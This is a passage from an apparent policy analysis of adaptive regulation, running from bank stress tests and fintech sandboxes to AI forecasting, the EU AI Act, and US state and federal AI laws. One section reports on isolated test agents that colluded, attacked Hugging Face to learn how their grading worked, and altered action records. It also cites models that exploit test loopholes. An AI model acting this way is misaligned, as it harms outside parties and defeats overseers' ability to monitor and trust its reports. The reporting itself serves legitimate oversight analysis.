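Regulators can also adapt without returning to Congress. In a stress test, they imagine a severe recession and calculate whether each bank would survive it. The scenario specifies how unemployment, house prices and other measures would change over time. Regulators then use models to estimate the bank's losses on each type of loan, its income over the same period, and how much capital it would have left.

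A bank with $7 billion of shareholders' capital and $100 billion of risk-adjusted assets might lose $8 billion and earn $3 billion in the scenario. That would leave it with $2 billion of capital, or 2 per cent of those assets. If the minimum is 4 per cent, it must raise another $2 billion now, before any recession comes.

The Fed and other regulators first did this publicly in 2009, during the crisis. They tested the 19 largest American bank holding companies and estimated that the group could lose about $600 billion over two years if the recession deepened. In May they announced that ten of the 19 needed more capital, about $75 billion in total. The banks had six months to raise it, and the Treasury promised to supply whatever they could not get from investors. Of the ten, only the car-loan company GMAC needed new government money.

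The exercise calmed investors because it gave figures for each bank and because the Treasury's promise made bad results bearable. European regulators' tests of 91 banks in July 2010 were less convincing. They found a total shortfall of only €3.5 billion. Ireland's two biggest banks passed, but by November the Irish government needed an international rescue, largely because of the country's banks.

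Dodd-Frank made regular stress tests mandatory, and the Fed rewrites the scenarios every year. This is adaptive governance with a short cycle, since the Fed can add a worrying development in the property market to the next scenario without a new law. But once banks know which loans do badly in the test, they can shift into equally risky ones that do better. If many banks make the same shift, they will all be exposed to the model's errors.

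The economists Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala found signs that the tests were becoming easy to predict. In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, they compared the losses the Fed projected for the same banks in 2013 and 2014 and found them almost perfectly correlated, so investors learned little new from the second test. The correlation does not prove that banks were gaming the test, because a bank with risky loans one year will usually have them the next.

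From 2002, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed mortgage giants, had to pass a stress test with published rules. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen concluded in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015) that the regulator never re-estimated the model and that the test assumed too mild a fall in house prices. Both companies met the standard until shortly before the government took them over in 2008.

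Keeping the Fed's stress-test models secret makes them harder for banks to game but also harder to challenge. Banking groups sued the Fed over this secrecy in December 2024, and in October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its models and take public comment on its scenarios. Outsiders could then find errors in the models, but banks would know much better what to prepare for.

A stress test can't reveal a danger that its scenarios leave out. Silicon Valley Bank was not due to take its first Fed stress test until 2024, partly because of the looser rules. Taking it earlier might not have helped much, because the Fed's main scenario for 2022 assumed a deep recession with very low interest rates, which would have raised the value of the bank's bonds. A wider set of scenarios, including one with sharply rising rates, would have been more useful than a harsher version of the same recession.

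### The countercyclical buffer

Banks usually lend too freely in good times and cut back in bad ones. In 2010 the Basel Committee, where bank regulators from the major economies agree on common standards, created a capital buffer to counter this. Banks build up extra capital during a lending boom, and regulators let them use it in a downturn to absorb losses and keep lending.

The Committee's guide for setting the buffer uses the credit gap, which is the ratio of household and business debt to GDP minus that ratio's long-run trend. If debt is 180 per cent of GDP and the trend is 174 per cent, the gap is 6 percentage points.

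| Credit gap | Extra capital, as a share of risk-adjusted assets |
|---|---|
| 2 points or less | None |
| Between 2 and 10 points | 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8 |
| 10 points or more | 2.5% |

A gap of 6 points therefore implies a buffer of 1.25 per cent, or £1.25 billion for a bank with £100 billion of risk-adjusted assets. Banks normally get up to a year's notice of an increase, but a cut takes effect at once.

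The Committee meant this formula as a starting point for judgement rather than an automatic trigger, partly because the gap can give the wrong signal in a recession. If GDP in the example fell by 10 per cent while debt stayed the same, the ratio would jump from 180 to 200 per cent. The formula would then give the maximum buffer just when banks needed relief. The trend is also hard to measure in real time. Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl showed in a 2011 study of American data that later revisions to the gap could be as large as the gap itself.

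The Bank of England has used its discretion freely. In March 2016 it announced a buffer of 0.5 per cent, then cancelled it in July, before it took effect, because of the vote to leave the European Union. In 2017 it announced increases that took the buffer to 1 per cent by late 2018. The formula gave zero each time, because the borrowing boom before 2008 had pushed the trend so high that British debt still looked low beside it. When Covid-19 arrived in March 2020, the Bank was able to cut the buffer to zero only because it had not followed the formula. It estimated that the cut could support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses.

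Discretion also allows officials to do nothing. The Fed adopted a framework for the buffer in 2016 but had still not raised it above zero by the end of 2025. It may have judged that its other requirements were high enough. But a regulator facing a popular boom can usually find reasons to wait. A formula is useful partly because officials have to explain why they are ignoring it.

### Fintech sandboxes

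Stress tests and buffers deal with banks that regulators already know. With new financial technology, or fintech, a start-up may not know which rules apply to it, and the regulator may not know how the product will behave. In 2016 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened a regulatory sandbox where firms could test such products on real customers. Dozens of countries have since copied the idea, and the European Union has extended it to AI.

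A firm must first show that its product is new, could benefit consumers and is ready to test, and that it needs the sandbox to test it. It then agrees a plan with the FCA that limits the number of customers and the length of the test, often to about six months, and sets out how it will protect people if something goes wrong. An unlicensed firm can get a restricted licence for the test. The FCA can also explain how it interprets a rule, waive some of its own rules (but not an act of Parliament), or promise not to punish a firm that keeps to the plan. At the end the firm reports its results and decides whether to seek a full licence. In the first year 146 firms applied, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 went on to test.

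The best-known study of the results is *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, by Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr and colleagues, which first appeared in 2020. After entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15 per cent more capital than comparable firms that had not entered, and their probability of raising any capital rose by half. Better firms may be more likely to get in, so the economists also compared early entrants with firms that the FCA accepted later, and got similar results. They concluded that the sandbox gave investors better information about the firms and reduced uncertainty about regulation.

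This is good evidence that the sandbox helped young firms raise money. It doesn't show whether their customers were safer, because the study measured investment, not complaints, losses or fraud. Investors may like a firm because it has a regulator's attention, or because its product is profitable in ways that customers will later regret.

The tests can also miss serious harm. If a product badly hurts one customer in a thousand, there is about an 82 per cent chance that a trial with 200 customers will include nobody who is badly hurt. A six-month trial in a good year will not show how a lending app treats people in a recession, and a small trial cannot show dangers that appear only when millions use the product. To learn about safety, the FCA would have to follow firms for years after they left the sandbox and compare their customers' losses with those of customers at similar firms that never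 took part.

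## How well have AI's capabilities and dangers been forecast?

Lawmakers writing rules for AI often have to cover models that nobody has built yet, so they depend more on forecasts than a financial regulator who runs a sandbox and has a real product to test. They need to know when AI will gain a particular ability, what harm could follow, and how. Over the past two years, most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. People named most of the main dangers in advance, but they often missed how the harm would come about.

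### Forecasts of what AI can do

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

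| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
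| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Apparently September 2026, with hundreds of other important problems solved by October |

In August 2025, as a member of a forecasting panel, Todd made a FrontierMath forecast that was higher than most, but even he did not expect AI to reach 97 per cent until 2030. He is not a neutral judge, since he chose which forecasts to score and had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030. But he counts his own forecasts among the failures. He also reports that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far.

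Some enthusiasts did much better on test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* assesses forecasts by 421 people surveyed by the AI Digest, an online publication. Half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for AI's score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7. Their forecasts were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test and a few points too high on a programming one. They were less accurate about revenue and public opinion. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the true figure, and overestimated threefold the number of Americans who would call technology the country's most important problem.

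A few forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, had AI automating its own development and becoming far more capable than people within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75 per cent.

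### Is this a bias or deep uncertainty?

If forecasters keep making the same error, officials can correct for it. Todd traced his error to two mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he set many of his forecasts halfway between the old rate and the new one. He had also misread how steady progress appears in test scores. When a score doubles from 2 to 4 per cent, the same rate of progress will later take it from 10 to 20 per cent, not from 10 to 12. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts became more accurate.

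This is encouraging, but the misses in the table are weaker evidence of a lasting bias than they look, because many of them share a cause. Anyone who expected the older, slower trend to return was likely to underestimate progress in both maths and programming. The misses are therefore closer to one surprise than to five, and the next surprise could go the other way. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that progress will slow by 2030 for lack of data or energy, but also that it will continue at the recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research.

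The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in its 2022 tournament overestimated how far climate technology would develop by 2024. A correction for underestimating AI might therefore make forecasts of other technologies worse.

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, are much harder to correct. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed four main methods for RAND:

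- **Surveys** ask AI researchers for dates. A large survey in 2023 gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than a similar survey had found a year before.
- **Forecasting platforms** pool many people's predictions. On one of them, Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.
- **Computing models** estimate when developers will have enough computing power, often by comparison with the human brain. The best-known model gave a date of about 2050 when it appeared in 2020, and gives about 2030 with newer data.
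- **Trend extrapolation** extends measured trends, such as the length of the tasks that AI can complete.

Some of this spread comes from definitions. Forecasting platforms need questions they can settle clearly, so they tend to choose easier targets, which brings the date forward. In the 2023 survey, the median date moved from 2047 to 2116 when the question was about the full automation of labour. The time businesses would need to put the machines to work can hardly explain all of that 69-year gap.

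The methods also share weaknesses. AGI has not arrived, so nobody has a track record of predicting it. Leading tests often become too easy within two years, and their questions can leak into models' training data. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude, and few independent teams have checked the forecasting models that rely on them. Many forecasters know one another and work with the same companies, so they may make the same mistakes.

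Sarma and colleagues trust the general shift towards earlier dates more than any particular date. They add that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data. They disagree, for example, about whether larger versions of today's models will be enough for AGI or a new design is needed. This is deep uncertainty, because experts disagree about how the system works as well as about the odds.

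Officials who forecast AI test scores a year or two ahead can therefore treat the error as a bias, and reduce it by extending the recent trend and checking the results often. They cannot correct forecasts of AGI or its effects on society this way, because taking ten years off a survey's median date would only replace one guess with another.

AI itself may improve some forecasts. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers still need to find out how well these systems handle conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Legislators need answers to conditional questions because they want to know how a proposed law would change a risk.

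### A scorecard of dangers

By the end of 2023, governments and companies had published lists of the AI risks they feared. OpenAI's safety framework that year tracked four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models that act autonomously. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at a summit in Britain, covered misuse, loss of control, cybersecurity, and wider concerns such as privacy and fairness.

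| Danger | What people expected before 2025 | What happened in 2025 and 2026 | What many missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | AI could help people make weapons | Companies could not rule out that new models would help novices | How soon this would happen |
| Cyberattack | AI could help attackers | Attackers used AI, and AI companies found weaknesses in widely used cryptography | How soon AI testing would expose such weaknesses |
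| Loss of control | A model could act autonomously and resist shutdown | Hundreds of AI agents under test attacked an outside company | Large-scale cooperation between agents |
| Harm to users | AI could manipulate people or invade their privacy | Parents sued OpenAI over their son's suicide | The danger of relying on a chatbot for emotional support |

Respondents to the AI Digest's survey gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for weapons risks from medium to high in 2025, but it did. Many had argued, it seems correctly, that models would struggle to invent new kinds of threat, but a model could also be rated high for giving meaningful help to people with basic training. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards that year because their tests could not rule out such help. These tests measure what a model can do but don't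 estimate how many people would try to use it for an attack.

Company safeguards may also miss other routes to the same harm. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on Bengio and colleagues' report, notes that only 3 per cent of 375 specialised biological AI tools had any safeguards.

In cybersecurity, Bengio and colleagues found growing evidence that criminals and government-linked groups were using AI in real attacks, as people had expected. A less familiar problem emerged on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the public faced no immediate threat, and they are keeping their methods secret.

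Governments had already developed new cryptographic standards because they feared that quantum computers would one day break the old ones. The new standards use different mathematics and do not share these weaknesses, so preparing for one threat also helped with another. But the companies do not seem to have expected the problem so soon. They had planned to switch their own systems to the new standards several years from now, and have brought the date forward to the first half of 2027.

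### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, while testing how well they could exploit software flaws. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models.

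Some of the agents' tasks were impossible because of unintended faults in the test, and the agents looked for a way to get a passing mark anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic marking worked, and do not seem to have been seeking power or freedom. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and some altered parts of the records of their actions.

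The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to analyse the records, so they may have missed some of what happened. Even so, Cotra called the incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier ones (Defense One, 2026).

Earlier that year METR, the research organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, had examined the most capable internal models at four AI companies. According to URIBurner's summary of the findings, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, agents could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but could not make them withstand efforts to shut them down. METR had therefore foreseen the general danger, but OpenAI's test depended on keeping the agents apart, and hundreds of them got around that separation.

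Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. Closer monitoring might have revealed this cooperation before the attack, even if nobody had predicted it.

### Harm to users and unexpected routes

OpenAI's 2023 framework was about catastrophes, so it had no category for harm to lonely or distressed people who come to rely on a chatbot. The closest category was persuasion, and the company removed it in April 2025. That August, the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. There had been some warning, because a mother had brought a similar case against another chatbot company, Character.AI, in 2024. But a government that relied on the framework for its list of dangers would have missed this one.

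Britain's experience with Covid-19 shows why forecasts need to cover how a danger will arise. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that pandemic influenza was at the top of the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020. Officials expected a pandemic, but their plans did not allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread. A law against "loss of control" could fail in a similar way if it required companies to test agents one at a time and the danger came from agents working together.

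### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

This resembles the Collingridge dilemma, but Collingridge expected a technology's effects to become clearer with time. With AI, a study of one model may be out of date by the time a government acts on it, because companies have already released a more capable model. Testing has also become less reliable. The July break-in began with agents trying to cheat on a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

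A government that delays regulating AI therefore has a strong reason to fund better tests and reports of real incidents in the meantime. Otherwise, in two years it may know little more than it does now and face much more capable models.

### How fast AI improves and how fast laws pass

From 2019 to 2025, the length of tasks that AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months, according to the METR figures that Sarma and colleagues cite. If that rate continued while a legislature spent three years on a law, the length would grow about 35-fold. An agent that could complete a one-hour task when drafting began could complete one that takes most of a working week by the time the law passed. More recent data suggest the pace may be faster.

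Even expert reviews of AI quickly go out of date. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. According to Todd, the length of task that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time reached three hours in April. The February figure was based on older models, so the change took longer than two months, but a legislator who relied on it that spring would have badly underestimated what AI could do. The previous edition of the review had also fallen behind and needed two updates within a year.

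The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. According to BISI, the Commission's enforcement powers start on August 2, 2026, more than five years after the proposal. Official risk planning can add to the delay. Britain's national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, according to Mengesha and colleagues. If a law takes three years to pass, the assessment could include a new danger too late for Parliament to legislate before it arrives.

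Executive officials can move faster. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request, so that officials could assess it. OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking abilities.

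Legislatures will have more time to respond to some effects of AI. Sarma and colleagues note that American factories took two to four decades to gain much productivity from electricity. AI is spreading faster, but lawmakers can probably still watch its effects on jobs develop over several years. Dangerous abilities can cause harm much sooner, even before a company releases the model. The agents in the July break-in ran partly on an internal OpenAI model, and Redwood Research estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model released that week, accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity. A law that applied only to released models would have missed much of the danger.

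## How do today's AI laws provide for their own revision?

The European Union's AI Act includes several procedures for revising it, but its biggest revision so far came from a new law that postponed many of its rules, days before the first of those were due to apply. California and New York require companies to review their safety plans every year, but mostly leave updates to the laws to legislators. The US government relies on voluntary promises, and Congress has repeatedly considered suspending state AI laws.

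### What the 2021 proposal left out

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by what their makers intended them to do. It would ban a few uses, such as public authorities scoring citizens. High-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants or marking exams, would need risk management, suitable data and human oversight. Most other uses would face few duties or none.

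The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems mainly according to their use. This approach fits general-purpose models badly, because the same model can draft a letter, write software or rank job applicants. The 2021 proposal had no rules for such models. Member governments began discussing general-purpose AI later that year, but negotiators worked out rules for the models themselves only after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They agreed on those rules in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on August 1, 2024.

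The Commission correctly predicted that employers and schools would use AI to judge people, and the harms it listed, such as discrimination, were real. But it did not foresee that a handful of companies would each supply one model for almost every use. A wrong forecast matters more in a binding law than in advice. The EU chose binding rules when most regulators were issuing guidelines and recommendations, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*.

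The 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act let the Commission update the list of high-risk uses, but only within eight named areas, such as education and employment. The Commission could not have used that power to add a model with no particular use. Predictive regulation can therefore fail even when its drafters expect to get details wrong, because they base the power to revise on the same assumptions about the technology as the original rules.

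The mistake did little harm because the law happened to still be a draft. If the EU had passed the proposal within a year, it would have needed a second law to cover the models behind ChatGPT.

### How the EU can change the Act

The Commission can change some parts of the AI Act through delegated acts, which are amendments it makes itself under powers given to it by the European Parliament and the Council, where member governments vote. It can add a use to the Act's list of high-risk uses if the new use is at least as risky as those already listed, and it can remove one that no longer poses a significant risk.

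The eight areas still limit this power. The Commission could add a new kind of software for monitoring workers, because employment is one of the areas. Adding companion chatbots would take a new law, because none of the areas covers them.

The Commission can also change the computing threshold for the most powerful models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Its developer must then test it for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. Models trained with less computing may become just as capable as chips and training methods improve, so the Commission can adjust the threshold or add other measures. The threshold is a starting point for judgement, like the credit gap in banking. The Commission can designate a model that falls below it, and a company whose model exceeds it can argue that the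 model should not be classed as a systemic risk.

A delegated act takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend to six. The Commission also needs time to consult experts and write the text, but the process should still be much faster than passing the original Act, which took more than three years.

The Act's duties on general-purpose models are broad, and a code of practice describes in detail how to meet them. The code can change without an amendment to the Act. Independent experts drafted the first version, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can choose not to sign it, but they must then show that they comply in some other way.

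The Commission must also review the Act on a schedule:

- every year, it considers whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses
- by August 2, 2028, and every four years after that, it reports on whether to add new high-risk areas
- by August 2, 2029, and every four years after that, it evaluates the whole Act

These are review clauses, so the Act stays as it is unless Parliament and the Council pass amendments.

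Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, most of the European Commission's powers to make delegated acts run for five years from August 1, 2024. The Commission must report on their use at least nine months before that period ends. The powers then continue for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension at least three months before the period ends, by about the start of May 2029.

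This resembles a sunset clause, but the power continues unless its opponents win a vote to end it. That default is sensible for a power to update rules, because if the power lapsed when nobody found time to vote, the duties would remain but the Commission could no longer adjust the list or the threshold. The drawback is that nobody has to defend how the Commission has used the power, though Parliament or the Council can revoke it at any time.

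### Will AI sandboxes produce evidence?

Regulatory sandboxes are supposed to supply some of the evidence the reviews will need. Every EU country must have at least one in operation by August 2, 2027. A company receives a report at the end of its test, and national authorities report every year on what they have learned. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) points out that the annual reports can recommend changes to the Act, which makes the sandboxes part of a wider system for learning about AI and revising the rules.

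The timing is poor because the first yearly report from a sandbox that opens on the last permitted day is not due until August 2028, the same month the Commission must decide whether the Act needs new high-risk areas.

Companies may also have little reason to take part. British financial regulators could waive some of their own rules for firms in their sandbox. In *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, Ahern (2025) explains that sandboxes under the Act cannot relax legal rules, and that a company leaving one gets no presumption that its product complies with the Act. A participant that follows its plan in good faith is safe from fines, but most of the Act's duties begin only when a product goes on sale, so there is little it could be fined for before then. Ahern also worries that companies will shop around for the country that interprets the rules most generously.

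The Act tells regulators both to learn and to help products reach the market faster, and these goals can conflict. Ruschemeier (2025), in *Experimental regulation for AI governance with regulatory sandboxes*, thinks the emphasis shifted towards market access during negotiations over the Act, and argues that sandboxes justify their cost only if regulators take learning seriously. The Act also lets companies test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox, and the 2026 law extended this option to more products. Regulators will probably learn less from companies that choose it.

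Sandboxes are unlikely to reveal much about the most dangerous models. Taking part is voluntary, and a short supervised trial of a hiring tool would show nothing about hundreds of agents working together inside an AI company.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that members approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The law took effect on July 27, six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

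| Provision | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| At least one sandbox in every country | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2027 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
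| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

The Omnibus made smaller changes too. Companies must now support their staff's knowledge of AI; the Act had previously required them to ensure that staff knew enough. AI in machinery moves mostly to the separate law on machines. The Commission's AI Office gained wider powers over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, including the power to inspect premises and impose fines.

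The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve codes of practice through a formal legal act. The Commission now publishes its opinion on whether a code is adequate instead. This makes codes quicker to revise but gives them less legal weight.

Lawmakers did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. They also did not change the provisions on the computing threshold, the high-risk list or the scheduled reviews.

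### Learning or retreat?

The official explanation for the delay is that the EU learned from experience. Companies were supposed to use technical standards to show that they complied, but the standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The EU concluded that the burden on companies was "heavier than expected" and that keeping the original dates would raise costs without good reason.

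Digital rights groups saw the changes as a retreat under pressure from industry. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, instead considers the Act too demanding and dismisses the changes as mostly cosmetic. She thinks they only give Brussels more time. If she is right, the same complaints will return as December 2027 approaches.

The EU delayed its high-risk rules in response to evidence about paperwork and preparation, which showed that it was not ready to enforce them. That evidence was useful, but the rules had not yet applied to anyone, so nobody could know whether they prevented discrimination or what they cost in practice. The EPA's reviews of soot, by contrast, assessed how much harm the pollution did.

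The new ban is a better example of learning. The Commission's 2025 proposal did not include it, but Parliament and the Council added it during the negotiations, after people had used chatbots and "nudification" apps to make sexual images of real women and children. The 2024 Act had not banned this, and lawmakers did so within months of seeing the harm. The same law loosened some rules and tightened others, whereas the major revisions to the American guidelines on genetic engineering all moved in the same direction.

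The 16-month delay will leave more products exempt even after the rules begin, because a high-risk system already on sale by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay on the market unchanged for years without meeting the rules, while a similar tool launched in January 2028 would have to comply at once. Companies update AI products often, so many products will soon lose the exemption, but some companies may avoid improvements in order to keep it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

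The Commission originally wanted the high-risk rules to start a set time after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with the dates in the table as the latest possible start. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, so that companies would know when to be ready. That seems wise, because many companies help to write the standards and, under the Commission's plan, would have gained from finishing them late. But companies can rely on the fixed dates only if lawmakers don't move them again.

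The Omnibus became law about eight months after the Commission proposed it, so the EU can legislate quickly when it faces a deadline. Those who wanted relief had to get a law passed, because the strict rules would otherwise have applied in August.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. As first passed, the act defined large developers by their spending on computing, with a threshold of $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended version closely follows California's law and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

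| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Trained with more than 10^26 calculations | The same |
| Companies with the most duties | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | The same |
| Review of a company's published safety framework | At least once a year | At least once a year |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
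| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Both states set their computing threshold at ten times the EU's and wrote it into statute. The revenue test exempts small firms and universities from many of the duties, but a well-funded start-up with no revenue could also escape them while training a dangerous model.

Neither law prescribes particular safeguards. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks, follow it, and keep it up to date. If it makes an important change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Company practice can therefore change much faster than the law, as it can on Norwegian oil rigs. But Norway has a regulator that checks the companies' work, while SB 53 doesn't assign any agency to judge whether a framework is good enough.

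SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's main definitions, starting by January 1, 2027. The state's emergency services office must publish a yearly summary of reported incidents from the same date. This is close to planned adaptation, but only the legislature can change the definitions, and it does not have to vote on the recommendations. New York gives officials a larger role. It is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services that will report every year and can make rules to carry out the law.

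California's law also provides evidence about models used internally, because large developers must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from those models. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the EU's Act, by contrast, generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. That exclusion matters because the July attack on Hugging Face began during a test.

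### Suspending state laws for a fixed term

Many technology companies would prefer one national law to different rules in every state. Congress can provide this through preemption, overriding state law with federal law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state level powers* describes how senators recast this ban on enforcement as a "temporary pause" and tied it to federal money for infrastructure.

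Negotiators cut the term to five years at the last minute, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. According to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025), the consumer group Public Citizen had calculated that the provision would block at least 200 state laws, from bans on deepfakes to rules for self-driving vehicles.

House Republican leaders tried again that autumn. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, reported that they were considering using the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, to enact preemption. StateScoop reported that the text released in December left preemption out. President Trump then signed an executive order directing officials to challenge state AI laws in court and draft a federal framework for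 Congress. According to DC Journal's *AI regulatory governance in 2026*, the framework was to exempt some state laws, including those on child safety and state government purchasing.

Later proposals have offered more in return for preempting state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years and write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger draft that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block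 unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

The states' AI laws were still in place in early December 2026. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the Democrats' midterm gains to leave these varied laws in place for now, but thinks the gains could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. Like the bills on Section 230, any AI bill that has not passed will lapse in January.

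A three-year limit on federal preemption of state AI laws is a sunset clause, but its expiry restores rules instead of removing them. If SB 53 had a three-year limit and California's legislature failed to renew it, companies would no longer have to comply with it. If Congress suspended SB 53 for three years and then did nothing, California could normally enforce it again. Delay favours companies in the first case, and states and the people their laws protect in the second.

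The second kind of sunset clause is safer for the public than a permanent override, and it could help Congress legislate, because companies that dislike state rules would have a reason to support a federal law before the suspension ended. But they would also have a reason to ask for an extension, which may be easier to get than a federal law, as the history of the ban on internet access taxes suggests.

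A suspension also prevents learning, because if no state can enforce a rule, nobody finds out what it costs or whether it works. California's law would return with definitions from 2025 unless its legislature had updated them. These problems matter less if federal rules apply during the suspension, as they would under the Senate draft, but they would have mattered a great deal under the ten-year ban. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every seven months, it would double 17 times in ten years, and nobody can sensibly forecast what such systems would do.

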